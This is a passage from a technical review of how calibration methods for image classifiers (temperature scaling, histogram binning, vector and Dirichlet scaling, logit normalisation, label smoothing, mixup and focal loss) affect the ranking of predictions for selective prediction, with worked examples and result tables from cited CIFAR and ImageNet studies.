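| (2, 0.6, −10) | 0.802 | 0.943 |

At T = 1, the input with logits (2, 0, 0) has the lower confidence because two other classes share the remaining probability. But its top logit has a larger lead over the next-highest logit (2 against 1.4), and confidence depends more on this lead as the temperature falls. Below T = 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87, this input has the higher confidence.

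As T approaches 0, ranking by MSP becomes ranking by the gap between the two largest logits, z_top − z_second. When T is very large, MSP_T is approximately (1/K)(1 + (z_top − z̄)/T), where z̄ is the average logit, so the ranking depends on z_top − z̄. The temperature therefore controls how much the many unlikely classes affect the ranking.

Most of the evidence below conflicts with Rabanser and Papernot's view of how much this can matter in practice. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), calls the effect on selective prediction negligible. Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can bring small improvements, but argue that two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures, so reordering affects a vanishingly small subset of inputs. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two inputs in the table have equal confidence at only one temperature but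 remain in the new order at every temperature below it. Moving T from 1 to 0.5 reorders every pair whose crossing point lies between those values, and there may be many such pairs.

With a thousand classes, the unlikely ones can together outweigh the runner-up in the sum in the formula for MSP_T. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, measured this for EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet classifier. At T = 1, the classes ranked hundredth and below had a combined weight about twice the runner-up's. When Cattelan and Silva chose T to minimise AURC, that combined weight fell to 0.005 times the runner-up's.

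### Why studies of temperature scaling disagree

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* and again reached a negative conclusion about popular calibration methods, including temperature scaling. They illustrated the finding with a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that calibration methods often only match average confidence to accuracy, and leave correct and incorrect predictions less well separated by confidence.

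That explanation is incomplete for temperature scaling, because a smaller gap in confidence does not harm selective prediction as long as the inputs stay in the same order of confidence.

Galil and colleagues got much more favourable results when they fitted T to log loss on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 45,000. Temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of the 523 classifiers and brought the weakest ones much closer to the average, but it lowered AUROC for others. Classifiers with a fitted T below 1 tended to gain, while those with T above 1 lost more often than they gained. The researchers found no such pattern for ECE.

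In experiments on 84 ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva searched for the temperature T with the lowest AURC and generally found it between 0 and 1. For an underconfident network, which needs a T below 1 for calibration, fitting T to log loss therefore moves it in the direction that usually helps the ranking. But an overconfident network needs a T above 1, which gives the unlikely classes more weight when the ranking would usually benefit from giving them less.

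Two of their networks show how much the effect of fitting T depends on the initial ranking. EfficientNet-V2-XL has high accuracy but an unusually poor ranking, with an AUROC of 0.773 for the MSP. Fitting T to log loss raised this to 0.811, and fitting T to AURC raised it to 0.861. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, started at 0.866, and neither fitted temperature changed this by more than 0.001.

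The studies therefore disagree mostly because they tested different networks. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR are typically overconfident, so their fitted T is above 1. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so there are few unlikely classes whose weight a lower T could remove. The ImageNet collections include many networks trained with label smoothing and similar techniques, which can make a network underconfident.

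The pattern that Galil and colleagues found for the direction of T is only a tendency, and T alone does not predict the size of a gain. The negative conclusion also covers a family of methods, several of which retrain the network and can do more damage than changing the temperature. For an overconfident network that ranks its predictions well, such as VGG16, temperature scaling looks nearly harmless.

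A developer who adjusts only T must still give up some calibration or some ranking quality if the T with the lowest log loss differs from the T with the lowest AURC. This limited conflict comes from using one number for two purposes, and a second adjustment can remove it.

### Four confidence scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared temperature scaling with two methods that train networks differently. They used three architectures: a small network with two convolutional layers, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. For each, they measured four versions on CIFAR-100, averaging over five random seeds:

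- the ordinary network, with MSP as its score
- the same score after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which partly replaces the labels of uncertain training examples during training
- a deep ensemble of five networks

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* gives the results in full. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Small network: ECE | Small network: E-AURC | ResNet-18: ECE | ResNet-18: E-AURC | WideResNet-50: ECE | WideResNet-50: E-AURC |
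|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The small network gives the clearest evidence that calibration can improve greatly with almost no change in selective prediction. Temperature scaling removed 94% of its ECE but changed its E-AURC by only 0.001.

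The results for the two larger networks are less informative, because temperature scaling did not calibrate them well. It lowered the ECE of the ResNet-18 by 13% and that of the WideResNet-50 by 24%, and left both at 4.5% or more. By comparison, the CIFAR-100 networks in the textbook's table all ended below 2.4%. Such a small change in confidence can't show how thorough calibration would affect the ranking.

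Self-adaptive training and ensembles improved both measures on every architecture. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only methods that re-rank predictions can meaningfully improve selective performance. This is true by definition for a fixed classifier, but the classifiers here are not fixed. An ensemble makes different mistakes from a single network, and usually fewer. E-AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises, at least for classifiers that are right more than about a third of the time, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking.

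The table gives little evidence that calibration and selective prediction conflict. The only sign of a conflict is in the WideResNet-50, where temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.016 but raised E-AURC by 0.001. On both larger networks, the ensemble had the best value on each measure.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning is more flexible than temperature scaling, which applies one formula to every confidence. It divides the held-out examples into bins by confidence, computes the share of correct predictions in each bin, and uses that share as the new confidence for every later input that falls in the bin.

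Inputs in the same bin then have equal scores, and a user who wants to accept only some of them has to choose at random. How much this harms selective prediction depends on how many inputs share each bin. For example, a calibrated score spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 has an AUROC of 0.722. Two equal bins reduce the AUROC to 0.667, but ten equal bins reduce it only to 0.720.

Neural networks rarely spread their confidence so evenly. Suppose 80% of inputs have a confidence above 0.94 and fall into the highest of 15 equal-width bins. The classifier is right on 99% of the more confident half of this bin and on 91% of the other half. Histogram binning gives every input in the bin a confidence of 0.95, which is perfectly calibrated for the bin as a whole. Before binning, a user who accepts 40% of all inputs could take the more confident half, with a risk of 1%. After binning, confidence no longer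 distinguishes the two halves, and the risk at that coverage is 5%.

Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits the positions of the steps to the data. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and marks each as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each prediction starts as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next, more confident group, the method merges the two and gives them their joint average. It repeats this until the averages never fall as confidence rises.

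These merges are less harmful than arbitrary bins because they occur where higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy. Isotonic regression cannot lower AUROC on the data used for fitting, but it can on new data, because a small fitting sample may contain chance reversals, and merging them discards a correct order.

With either method, a system can easily avoid the damage from ties by reporting the new confidence to users while still using the old score to decide which inputs to reject. This doesn't change the calibration of the reported confidence, and the system accepts exactly the inputs that the original classifier would have accepted at the same coverage.

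### Vector and Dirichlet scaling

A calibration method can also treat classes differently. Vector scaling gives each class k its own multiplier and offset, so that the new logit is

z′_k = w_k z_k + b_k

Dirichlet scaling multiplies the logarithms of all the class probabilities by a full K × K matrix and adds an offset for each class, so the new score for one class can depend on the old probabilities of all the others. Both methods are usually fitted by minimising log loss, sometimes with a penalty on large parameters.

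Class-specific offsets can easily change the ranking. Consider inputs with logits (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.8, 0), which have MSPs of 0.787 and 0.752. Adding 0.5 to the logit of the middle class changes these to 0.736 and 0.833. The new order is better if the network underestimates the probability of the middle class, but worse if the offset reflects chance variation in the held-out sample.

When there are many classes, a flexible rescaling method can fit chance differences between them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so vector scaling has 2,000 parameters and Dirichlet scaling has 1,001,000, while a held-out sample of 5,000 images contains only about five per class. If a network's predictions of some class are right 80% of the time and the sample contains five of those predictions, there is a 33% probability that all five are right and a 26% probability that at most three are. Two classes with equal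 accuracy can therefore look very different in the sample, and a flexible method may rank one above the other because of chance alone. It may also change the predicted classes, which temperature scaling never does.

The extra flexibility sometimes improves calibration very little. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) compared these approaches on networks that average several randomised runs. For a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered a class-wise version of the ECE from 20.5% to 10.8%, and vector scaling lowered it to 10.7%. Correcting the outputs with a more powerful method, a small neural network with 100 hidden units, raised it to 32.9%. The small network classified the calibration sample with 100% accuracy, a clear sign of overfitting.

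According to Rabanser and Papernot, Le Coz and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered AUROC, a measure of ranking. This is strong evidence against using these methods to select inputs, although how they were fitted and the size of the held-out sample also matter.

The finding contradicts advice in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, where Rabanser recommends vector and Dirichlet scaling because they can change how predictions are ranked by confidence. Rabanser's paper with Papernot advises against both methods. A fixed classifier's selective performance can improve only if the ranking changes, but most possible changes would make the ranking worse.

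### Normalising the logits

The post-hoc methods so far aim at calibration, and any effect on the ranking is a by-product. Cattelan and Silva instead adjusted the confidence score to minimise AURC directly. Their best method first subtracts the average logit μ and then divides by a measure of the overall size of the logits, the p-norm:

g = (z_top − μ) / (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The score g is the largest normalised logit, computed without the softmax. Multiplying all of an input's logits by the same positive number leaves g unchanged. Only p needs tuning. Cattelan and Silva tried whole numbers up to 10 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on held-out images.

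The effect of p is easiest to see with many classes. The following table compares two hypothetical inputs to a classifier with 1,000 classes. For both inputs, the average logit is zero, and the 998 classes below the runner-up have logits just under zero.

| Largest logit | Runner-up | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 | g with p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.741 | 0.9996 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.929 |

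MSP at T = 1 ranks the input with a largest logit of 10 higher, although its runner-up is close behind. The input with a largest logit of 8 has a clear winner, but the 998 unlikely classes take up 0.25 of the probability. Raising the logits to the fifth power makes those near zero negligible in the sum, so g ranks the input with the clear winner higher. A low temperature has a similar effect. Ranking by MSP at temperature T is the same as applying the p-norm formula, without subtracting the mean, to exp(z) with p = 1/T.

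To compare classifiers of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva divided the E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking. This normalised AURC is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one. They tuned each method on 5,000 ImageNet images, tested it on 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
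| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | 0 |
| MSP, T fitted to log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, T fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Lead over the runner-up logit | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Largest normalised logit, p fitted to AURC | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalised logit cut the normalised AURC by about 62%. With MSP, this network could not reach an error rate of 2% at any coverage, but after a post-hoc adjustment of its score, it reached 2% while classifying 55% of the images.

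The same method made the ranking worse for VGG16, so Cattelan and Silva add a fallback that keeps the MSP unless the new score has a lower AURC on the held-out images. This rule can choose the worse score only through sampling error, which would disappear with unlimited held-out data. The averages in the table assume such a rule, since they count all losses, and gains below 0.01, as zero. They therefore measure how much a user who applies the fallback could gain, not the effect of applying each method to every network.

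Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. The gains required little held-out data. With 500 images, about one for every two classes, the normalised logit gave an average gain of 0.067, almost the same as with 5,000, while the gain from fitting T to AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. The choice of p mattered more than the amount of data. Fixing p at 2 gave an average gain of only 0.015, compared with 0.068 when it was fixed at 5.

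The improvement also carried over to corrupted images without new tuning. Cattelan and Silva tested a ResNet-50 that was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On images with the second of five levels of corruption, such as blur or noise, its accuracy fell to 58.9%. Rejecting the images with the lowest confidence scores could restore its accuracy to 80.8%, leaving it to classify 52.3% of the images when the score was MSP and 58.6% when it was the normalised logit.

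The networks that improved most with normalisation had more moderate MSPs, and tuning generally made their confidences more extreme. This surprised Cattelan and Silva, who had expected normalisation to help by reducing overconfidence, but the networks with very high MSPs tended to rank their errors well already. Reducing overconfidence therefore does not reliably improve rejection, and making a network more confident can improve its ranking.

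### Calibrating a score after improving its ranking

The normalised logit g lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability of being correct, so its values of 0.994 and 0.929 in the 1,000-class example do not measure how often such predictions are right. Cattelan and Silva also tested applying a softmax to the normalised logits, with a temperature tuned for AURC. This ranked errors nearly as well as g, but did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes harmed it. Temperature scaling fitted to log loss gave the best calibration of the methods they compared, but improved ranking much less.

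They take these results as evidence that calibration and selective classification are distinct problems, and that optimising one may harm the other. The results do show that tuning for AURC is not enough for calibration. They don't show that a user must choose, because any strictly increasing function can convert g into a probability without changing its order. A logistic curve is a simple choice:

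Pr(prediction is right) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·g + b))), with a > 0

A developer can fit the logistic parameters a and b by minimising log loss on a held-out sample, with each prediction labelled right or wrong. This can lower the ECE without harming the ranking. If accuracy is not a logistic function of g, some calibration error will remain. Isotonic regression can fit other shapes, and the system can still use g itself to decide which inputs to reject.

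This second step calibrates only the confidence in the predicted class. An application that needs probabilities for all classes can get them from ordinary temperature scaling and use g for rejection, though the two methods may assign different probabilities to the same prediction.

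## Experiments with training losses meant to improve calibration

Training losses meant to improve calibration change how the network learns, unlike post-hoc methods, which don't change the network. These losses can therefore alter its predictions as well as its confidence in them. The strongest evidence that calibration methods harm selective prediction comes from these losses, particularly label smoothing.

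### Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Ordinary training minimises the log loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class y. The target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. No finite logits reach that target, so a network can keep lowering its training loss by making its logits more extreme, even on images it already classifies correctly.

Label smoothing moves a little of the target to all K classes. The target for class k becomes

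t_k = (1 − α)·1[k = y] + α/K

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is now lowest when the true class's logit leads the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and a larger lead raises the loss again.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, x_a and x_b, with labels blended in the same proportion:

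x̃ = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b and ỹ = λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b

A blend of 90% cat and 10% truck has a target of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for truck. The proportion λ is drawn at random, usually from a Beta(a, a) distribution. At the common setting a = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a weight that shrinks as the network gets surer of the true class:

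−(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

With γ = 3, the weight is 0.729 when p_y is 0.1 and 0.001 when p_y is 0.9, so training concentrates on images the network gets wrong or barely gets right.

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues point out that focal loss is not strictly proper, which means that predicting the true probabilities does not always minimise the expected loss. With two classes and γ = 3, the expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.53 when the true probability is 0.6, at 0.65 when it is 0.9, and at 0.78 when it is 0.99. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 distorts the probabilities less, with minima at 0.59, 0.86 and 0.94 in the same cases.

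Both losses therefore push predictions towards underconfidence, which can cancel the overconfidence of an ordinary network. Both sequences still rise with the true probability, so a two-class network that minimised either loss exactly would keep the ideal ranking. If these methods harm selective prediction, the harm must come from how real networks fall short of that minimum.

### The CIFAR experiments

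The main tests are in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, where Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary training with these three methods and two others. One, L1 regularisation, penalises large logits. The other, class-wise self-distillation (CS-KD), penalises differences between the network's predictions for two images of the same class. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per method, and always used the MSP as the confidence score. They took the strength settings for most methods from earlier work on calibration. Their label smoothing moved 0.05 of the target away from the true class.

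For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss cut it to 1.60%. The table shows how well the same networks separated wrong predictions from correct ones. Its last column gives the share of wrong predictions accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones.

| Training method | AUROC | AURC | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 45% |
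| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 46% |
| L1 regularisation | 0.872 | 0.0142 | 46% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 41% |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.0180 | 44% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 45% |

Accuracy explains very little of these differences, because an ideal ranking would give all six networks an AURC of about 0.002. Nearly all of the increase under label smoothing therefore comes from worse ranking.

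The last column uses a threshold that accepts almost every correct prediction. At that threshold, label smoothing accepts no more errors than ordinary training, and mixup accepts fewer. The extra errors must therefore appear at higher thresholds, where some wrong predictions now rank among the most confident. AURC gives such errors the most weight, which is why it more than doubled.

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by between 0.06 and 0.09 on all four architectures on CIFAR-10. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100, about 0.02 for ResNet110 and 0.01 for WideResNet and DenseNet. Focal loss did much less harm. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a slightly different training schedule, the ResNet110 trained with focal loss on CIFAR-10 had a higher AUROC than the ordinary one, 0.907 against 0.901. The AUROC with label smoothing was again much lower, at 0.814.

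The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which reached accuracies of 70.2% and 76.1%. The calibration methods again gave worse failure prediction than ordinary training. The ImageNet results matter because CIFAR-10, with only ten classes and tiny images, could have been a special case.

### When higher accuracy hides a worse ranking

Mixup produced some exceptions on CIFAR-100. In Zhu and colleagues' first experiments, it lowered the AURC of a WideResNet from 0.0520 to 0.0505 but raised its E-AURC from 0.0302 to 0.0320. The same happened with DenseNet. AURC fell because the gain in accuracy from mixup outweighed a slightly worse ranking.

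The WideResNet's advantage disappeared in the later experiments, where the two effects are easier to see. Mixup raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% but lowered AUROC from 0.885 to 0.876, and AURC stayed at 0.047. A user who accepts the network's predictions on nearly every input would prefer the mixup network for its accuracy, but one who accepts only the most confident predictions may not.

On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered both AURC and E-AURC only for ConvMixer, the fourth architecture. The E-AURC fell from 0.0412 to 0.0394, but this drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of a better ranking.

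### The explanation from lower confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that the damage occurs because these methods reduce overconfidence by penalising confidence on the whole dataset, which erases information about how hard each example is. As evidence, they show that mixup and label smoothing lowered the average confidence of correct predictions during training. Both methods also improved the overall ECE but worsened the ECE computed on correct predictions alone.

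That second comparison proves very little. Accuracy among correct predictions is 1 in every bin, so their ECE is 1 minus their average confidence, and any method that lowers their confidence will raise it. Take the earlier classifier that is right on 90% of an easier half of its inputs and 60% of a harder half. If it assigns overconfident values of 0.99 and 0.8, the ECE on its correct predictions is 0.086. If it assigns the calibrated values of 0.9 and 0.6, that ECE rises to 0.22, although the ranking is the same.

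The later paper recasts the argument in terms of grouping loss, the loss from giving the same score to inputs with different chances of being right. Zhu and colleagues looked at predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and concluded that label smoothing mixed right and wrong ones together more than ordinary training did. The two sets of predictions are not quite comparable. If the researchers kept their earlier setting, 0.95 was the smoothed target for the true class, so the network trained on it would give its most confident predictions scores near 0.95, while an ordinary network's would be near 1.

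It is still plausible that a method can erase information about difficulty. Under the log loss, the logits of easy examples can keep growing for longer than those of hard ones, whereas label smoothing gives both the same finite target. But a drop in confidence on every input can reorder the inputs only if it affects some more than others, and this explanation leaves open which ones and why.

### An uneven pull on the largest logit

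Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, offer a more specific mechanism. They compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits. Let q_k be the true probability of class k for a given input, and p_k the network's softmax probability. The gradients of the expected loss are

ordinary training: p_k − q_k

label smoothing: p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K

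Subtracting the first from the second leaves α(q_k − 1/K), which is what label smoothing adds. For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. The extra gradient on the largest logit is therefore

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the largest logit down. Label smoothing holds down confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right than for those that are likely to be wrong. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.0989 for a prediction that is 99% likely to be right, but only 0.0299 for one that is 30% likely to be right.

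The same effect appears in individual training images, where label smoothing restrains confident right predictions but does almost nothing extra to confident wrong ones. Suppose the network predicts a class with probability 0.95. If the prediction is right, ordinary training pushes the class's logit up with a gradient of size 0.05, while label smoothing pushes it down with a gradient of almost the same size. If the prediction is wrong, both losses push the logit down, with gradients of size 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.9499 for label smoothing.

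The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the effect on the predicted class's lead over a rival class j is more informative. Label smoothing adds a pull of α(q_top − q_j) against that lead. If the rival is actually more likely, the pull is negative, so label smoothing weakens the correction that ordinary training would make.

Label smoothing would not change how inputs are ranked by confidence if the network fitted its targets exactly, because smoothed targets put inputs in the same order as the true probabilities. Xia and colleagues argue that a network fits some kinds of input better than others. Two inputs can then have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) but different chances of error, and label smoothing lowers confidence more for the one less likely to be misclassified.

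The argument concerns gradients during training, but selective prediction concerns new inputs, so the uneven treatment would have to carry over to images the network has not seen. Networks also often classify nearly all of their training images correctly by the end of training, which leaves few errors for the mechanism to act on.

Xia and colleagues looked for signs of this in held-out images. When they compared predictions with the same MSP, the wrong ones had larger top logits than the right ones in networks trained with label smoothing, while the two groups had similar top logits after ordinary training. They found this pattern in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-S-16) on ImageNet, in a network that labels street scenes, and in a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but the results do not rule out other causes.

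If a positive α does the harm, a negative α might reverse it, but Xia and colleagues could not get stable enough training runs to test this. A negative α makes the targets for the wrong classes negative, so the network can lower its loss without limit by driving the probabilities of those classes towards zero.

### ImageNet, street scenes and sketches

Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing by training networks that differed only in α. They avoided mixup because it also changes the labels. They evaluated the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer on 40,000 ImageNet images. They also trained DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

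The risk-coverage curves for these networks cross. At full coverage, label smoothing gives a slightly lower error rate. As the user rejects more predictions, ordinary training soon does better, and a larger α widens the gap. On ImageNet, every network trained with label smoothing had close to zero coverage when the researchers limited the risk to 1%. Enough of their most confident predictions were wrong that almost no threshold could meet the limit.

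In one Cityscapes scene, two versions of a segmentation network, one trained with label smoothing and one without, labelled part of a pavement as road. The version trained without label smoothing ranked those pixels as much more uncertain than the other did, so a rejection rule would have been more likely to reject them.

If uneven fit is the cause, adding inputs that the network has learnt less well should make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues tested this by combining the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of ImageNet classes. They kept each ResNet-50's predictions for only the 10% of images with the highest confidence (9,088 images).

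| Training | Photographs accepted | Errors among them | Sketches accepted | Errors among them | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

Label smoothing with α = 0.3 doubled the number of accepted sketches and multiplied the errors among them by almost nine. Errors among photographs rose less than threefold. The trend was weaker in the vision transformer, whose overall error rate at this coverage rose from 1.4% to 6.0%.

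The harm to selective prediction was smaller on two tables of customer data, where Xia and colleagues trained small networks to make yes-or-no predictions. They used a very high α of 0.6 and kept 80% of the data for testing so that the networks had less to learn from. AURC still got worse, but few errors remained to measure it with. They suggest that simple data are easier to fit evenly.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a different result for a related kind of ranking, whether a model is more uncertain on items with more ambiguous labels. The correlation between uncertainty and ambiguity stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of label smoothing, close to the 0.487 with ordinary labels. However, ambiguity is not the same as error, and an average correlation can hide a few very confident mistakes.

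Xia and colleagues establish experimentally that label smoothing harms ranking. They treat calibration as a separate task and did not set out to measure it. Their experiments do not show whether the networks with the worst ranking were also the best calibrated, so they cannot show that better calibration caused the harm.

### Why normalising the logits undoes the damage

Cattelan and Silva found that the normalised logit, which divides the largest logit by the p-norm of all the logits, greatly improved the ranking of predictions by confidence for some networks but did not help others. Xia and colleagues connect this difference to label smoothing. Normalisation brought their label-smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones in selective prediction, and the label-smoothed networks kept their higher accuracy at full coverage. Normalisation made little difference to the ordinary networks.

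The explanation starts from the finding that, among predictions with equal MSP, a label-smoothed network's errors have larger top logits. MSP ignores this clue, but the normalised logit uses it. Consider two inputs to a classifier with 1,000 classes, where the other 998 logits are just under zero and p is 5:

| Largest logit | Runner-up | MSP | Normalised logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.63 | 0.70 | 0.969 |
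| 10 | 9.04 | 0.70 | 0.910 |

Of two inputs with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), the one with the larger top logit gets the lower normalised score. Under label smoothing, that input is more likely to be misclassified, so ranking it lower improves selective prediction. After ordinary training, the size of the top logit adds hardly any information beyond the MSP, so normalisation can do little to improve the ranking.

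Xia and colleagues also prove that if all logits are positive, adding the same amount to each lowers the normalised score but leaves the softmax unchanged. The proof does not apply directly to Cattelan and Silva's formula, which subtracts the average logit first and so cancels any uniform shift. In the networks tested, the average was close to zero and the few largest logits dominated both scores. When only those few logits rise together, as in the table, subtracting the average makes little difference.

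This account also explains why an accurate network can rank its errors poorly. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the published training code for several accurate families of networks, including EfficientNet-V2, whose largest version gained so much from normalisation in Cattelan and Silva's tests. Developers had chosen those training recipes to maximise accuracy at full coverage, where label smoothing helps.

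Normalisation does not always work. In one street scene, a large group of mislabelled pixels still had high confidence after normalisation. The ordinary network was also confident about many of those pixels, so label smoothing was probably not the main cause there.

### The case for suitable calibration

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, dispute the claim that calibration generally harms failure prediction. They argue that many methods go wrong by overcorrecting for assumed overconfidence, which leaves the network underconfident. If the confidence threshold is fixed, an underconfident system sends too many correct predictions to human experts, but a user could avoid this by lowering the threshold.

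Their remedy is a form of temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each class. It first measures the average confidence minus the accuracy on images of each class, which is positive for overconfident classes and negative for underconfident ones. After rescaling these gaps so that the largest is 1, it sets

T_k = T · (1 + γ · gap_k)

where T is the ordinary temperature and γ is a number between −1 and 1 that the user tunes. (This γ has nothing to do with focal loss.) With a positive γ, overconfident classes get a higher temperature and underconfident classes a lower one.

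Ao and colleagues compared this with several training losses, using ResNet-50 networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class version of ImageNet with smaller images.

| Method | ECE on Tiny-ImageNet | ECE on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.77% | 6.51% |
| Label smoothing | 3.07% | 2.79% |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 1.86% | 1.49% |
| Focal loss | 3.10% | 3.78% |
| Sample-dependent focal loss | 2.84% | 3.61% |
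| Temperature scaling | 1.40% | 5.34% |
| Class-wise temperatures | 1.05% | 1.38% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, all four modified training losses turned an overconfident network into an underconfident one. Ao and colleagues then rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions, measured by softmax entropy. The label-smoothed network was the most accurate at full coverage but fell behind once they had rejected 5% of the images. As rejection increased, only temperature scaling and class-wise temperatures did better than ordinary training. Class-wise temperatures outperformed plain temperature scaling most clearly between 15% and 40% rejection.

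These results support the claim that calibration can help rejection, but they also support Zhu and colleagues on training losses. Margin-based label smoothing halved the ECE on Tiny-ImageNet but did not improve on the ordinary network at rejection. Both methods that helped were post-hoc.

Results on ImageNet from Ao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Before calibration, a Swin Transformer was the most accurate of the networks they compared, but a vision transformer overtook it once they had rejected 15% of the images. After calibration with class-wise temperatures, the Swin Transformer kept its lead until they had rejected 30%. It belongs to a family whose training code includes label smoothing, and it was underconfident before calibration. Post-hoc calibration may therefore have undone some of the harm from label smoothing, which people also use to improve calibration.

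### Penalising calibration error directly

Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss affect calibration indirectly. A more direct approach adds a measure of calibration error to the training loss. Ordinary ECE is awkward for this purpose because predictions jump from one bin to the next. Soft ECE avoids the jumps by letting each prediction belong partly to several bins. The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) uses no bins at all. If s_i is the confidence in prediction i, and c_i is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

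MMCE² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − s_i)(c_j − s_j) k(s_i, s_j)

where k is large when the two confidences are close together.

Neither penalty rewards a network for giving right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. Both are zero if the network gives every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. In an overconfident bin, the gradient of the ECE is the same for every prediction, so the penalty pushes confidence down equally for right and wrong predictions. Any incentive to separate them must come from the log loss used alongside the penalty.

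In principle, adding a calibration penalty to the log loss is safer than label smoothing. The true probabilities minimise the log loss and have no calibration error, so the penalty does not change the best solution. In practice, however, a network may classify all its training images correctly. The calibrated confidence on those images is then 1, so the penalty encourages the overconfidence it is meant to prevent, unless it is computed on held-out data.

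Zhou and colleagues, who base their own calibration loss on selective classification, cite an earlier argument that focal loss may suppress information about each example's difficulty, which would limit what post-hoc calibration can achieve. Later variants of focal loss are meant to avoid this by adapting its strength.

### Lower calibration error or lower confidence

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet110 indicate that lowering the ECE did not itself harm the ranking. Focal loss reduced the ECE by more than twice as much as mixup did, yet it lowered AUROC by only 0.001, compared with 0.038 for mixup. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues report that focal loss cut a DenseNet's ECE from 8.00% to 1.35%, while AUROC fell only from 0.862 to 0.861.

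Lowering confidence on every input is not enough to cause the harm either. At the settings used in the two-class example, focal loss favours much lower confidence than label smoothing, but it did far less harm in the experiments. Temperature scaling also lowers an overconfident network's confidence on every input. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it reduced the AUROC of the ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.892, a much smaller drop than label smoothing caused, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced AUROC by only 0.003.

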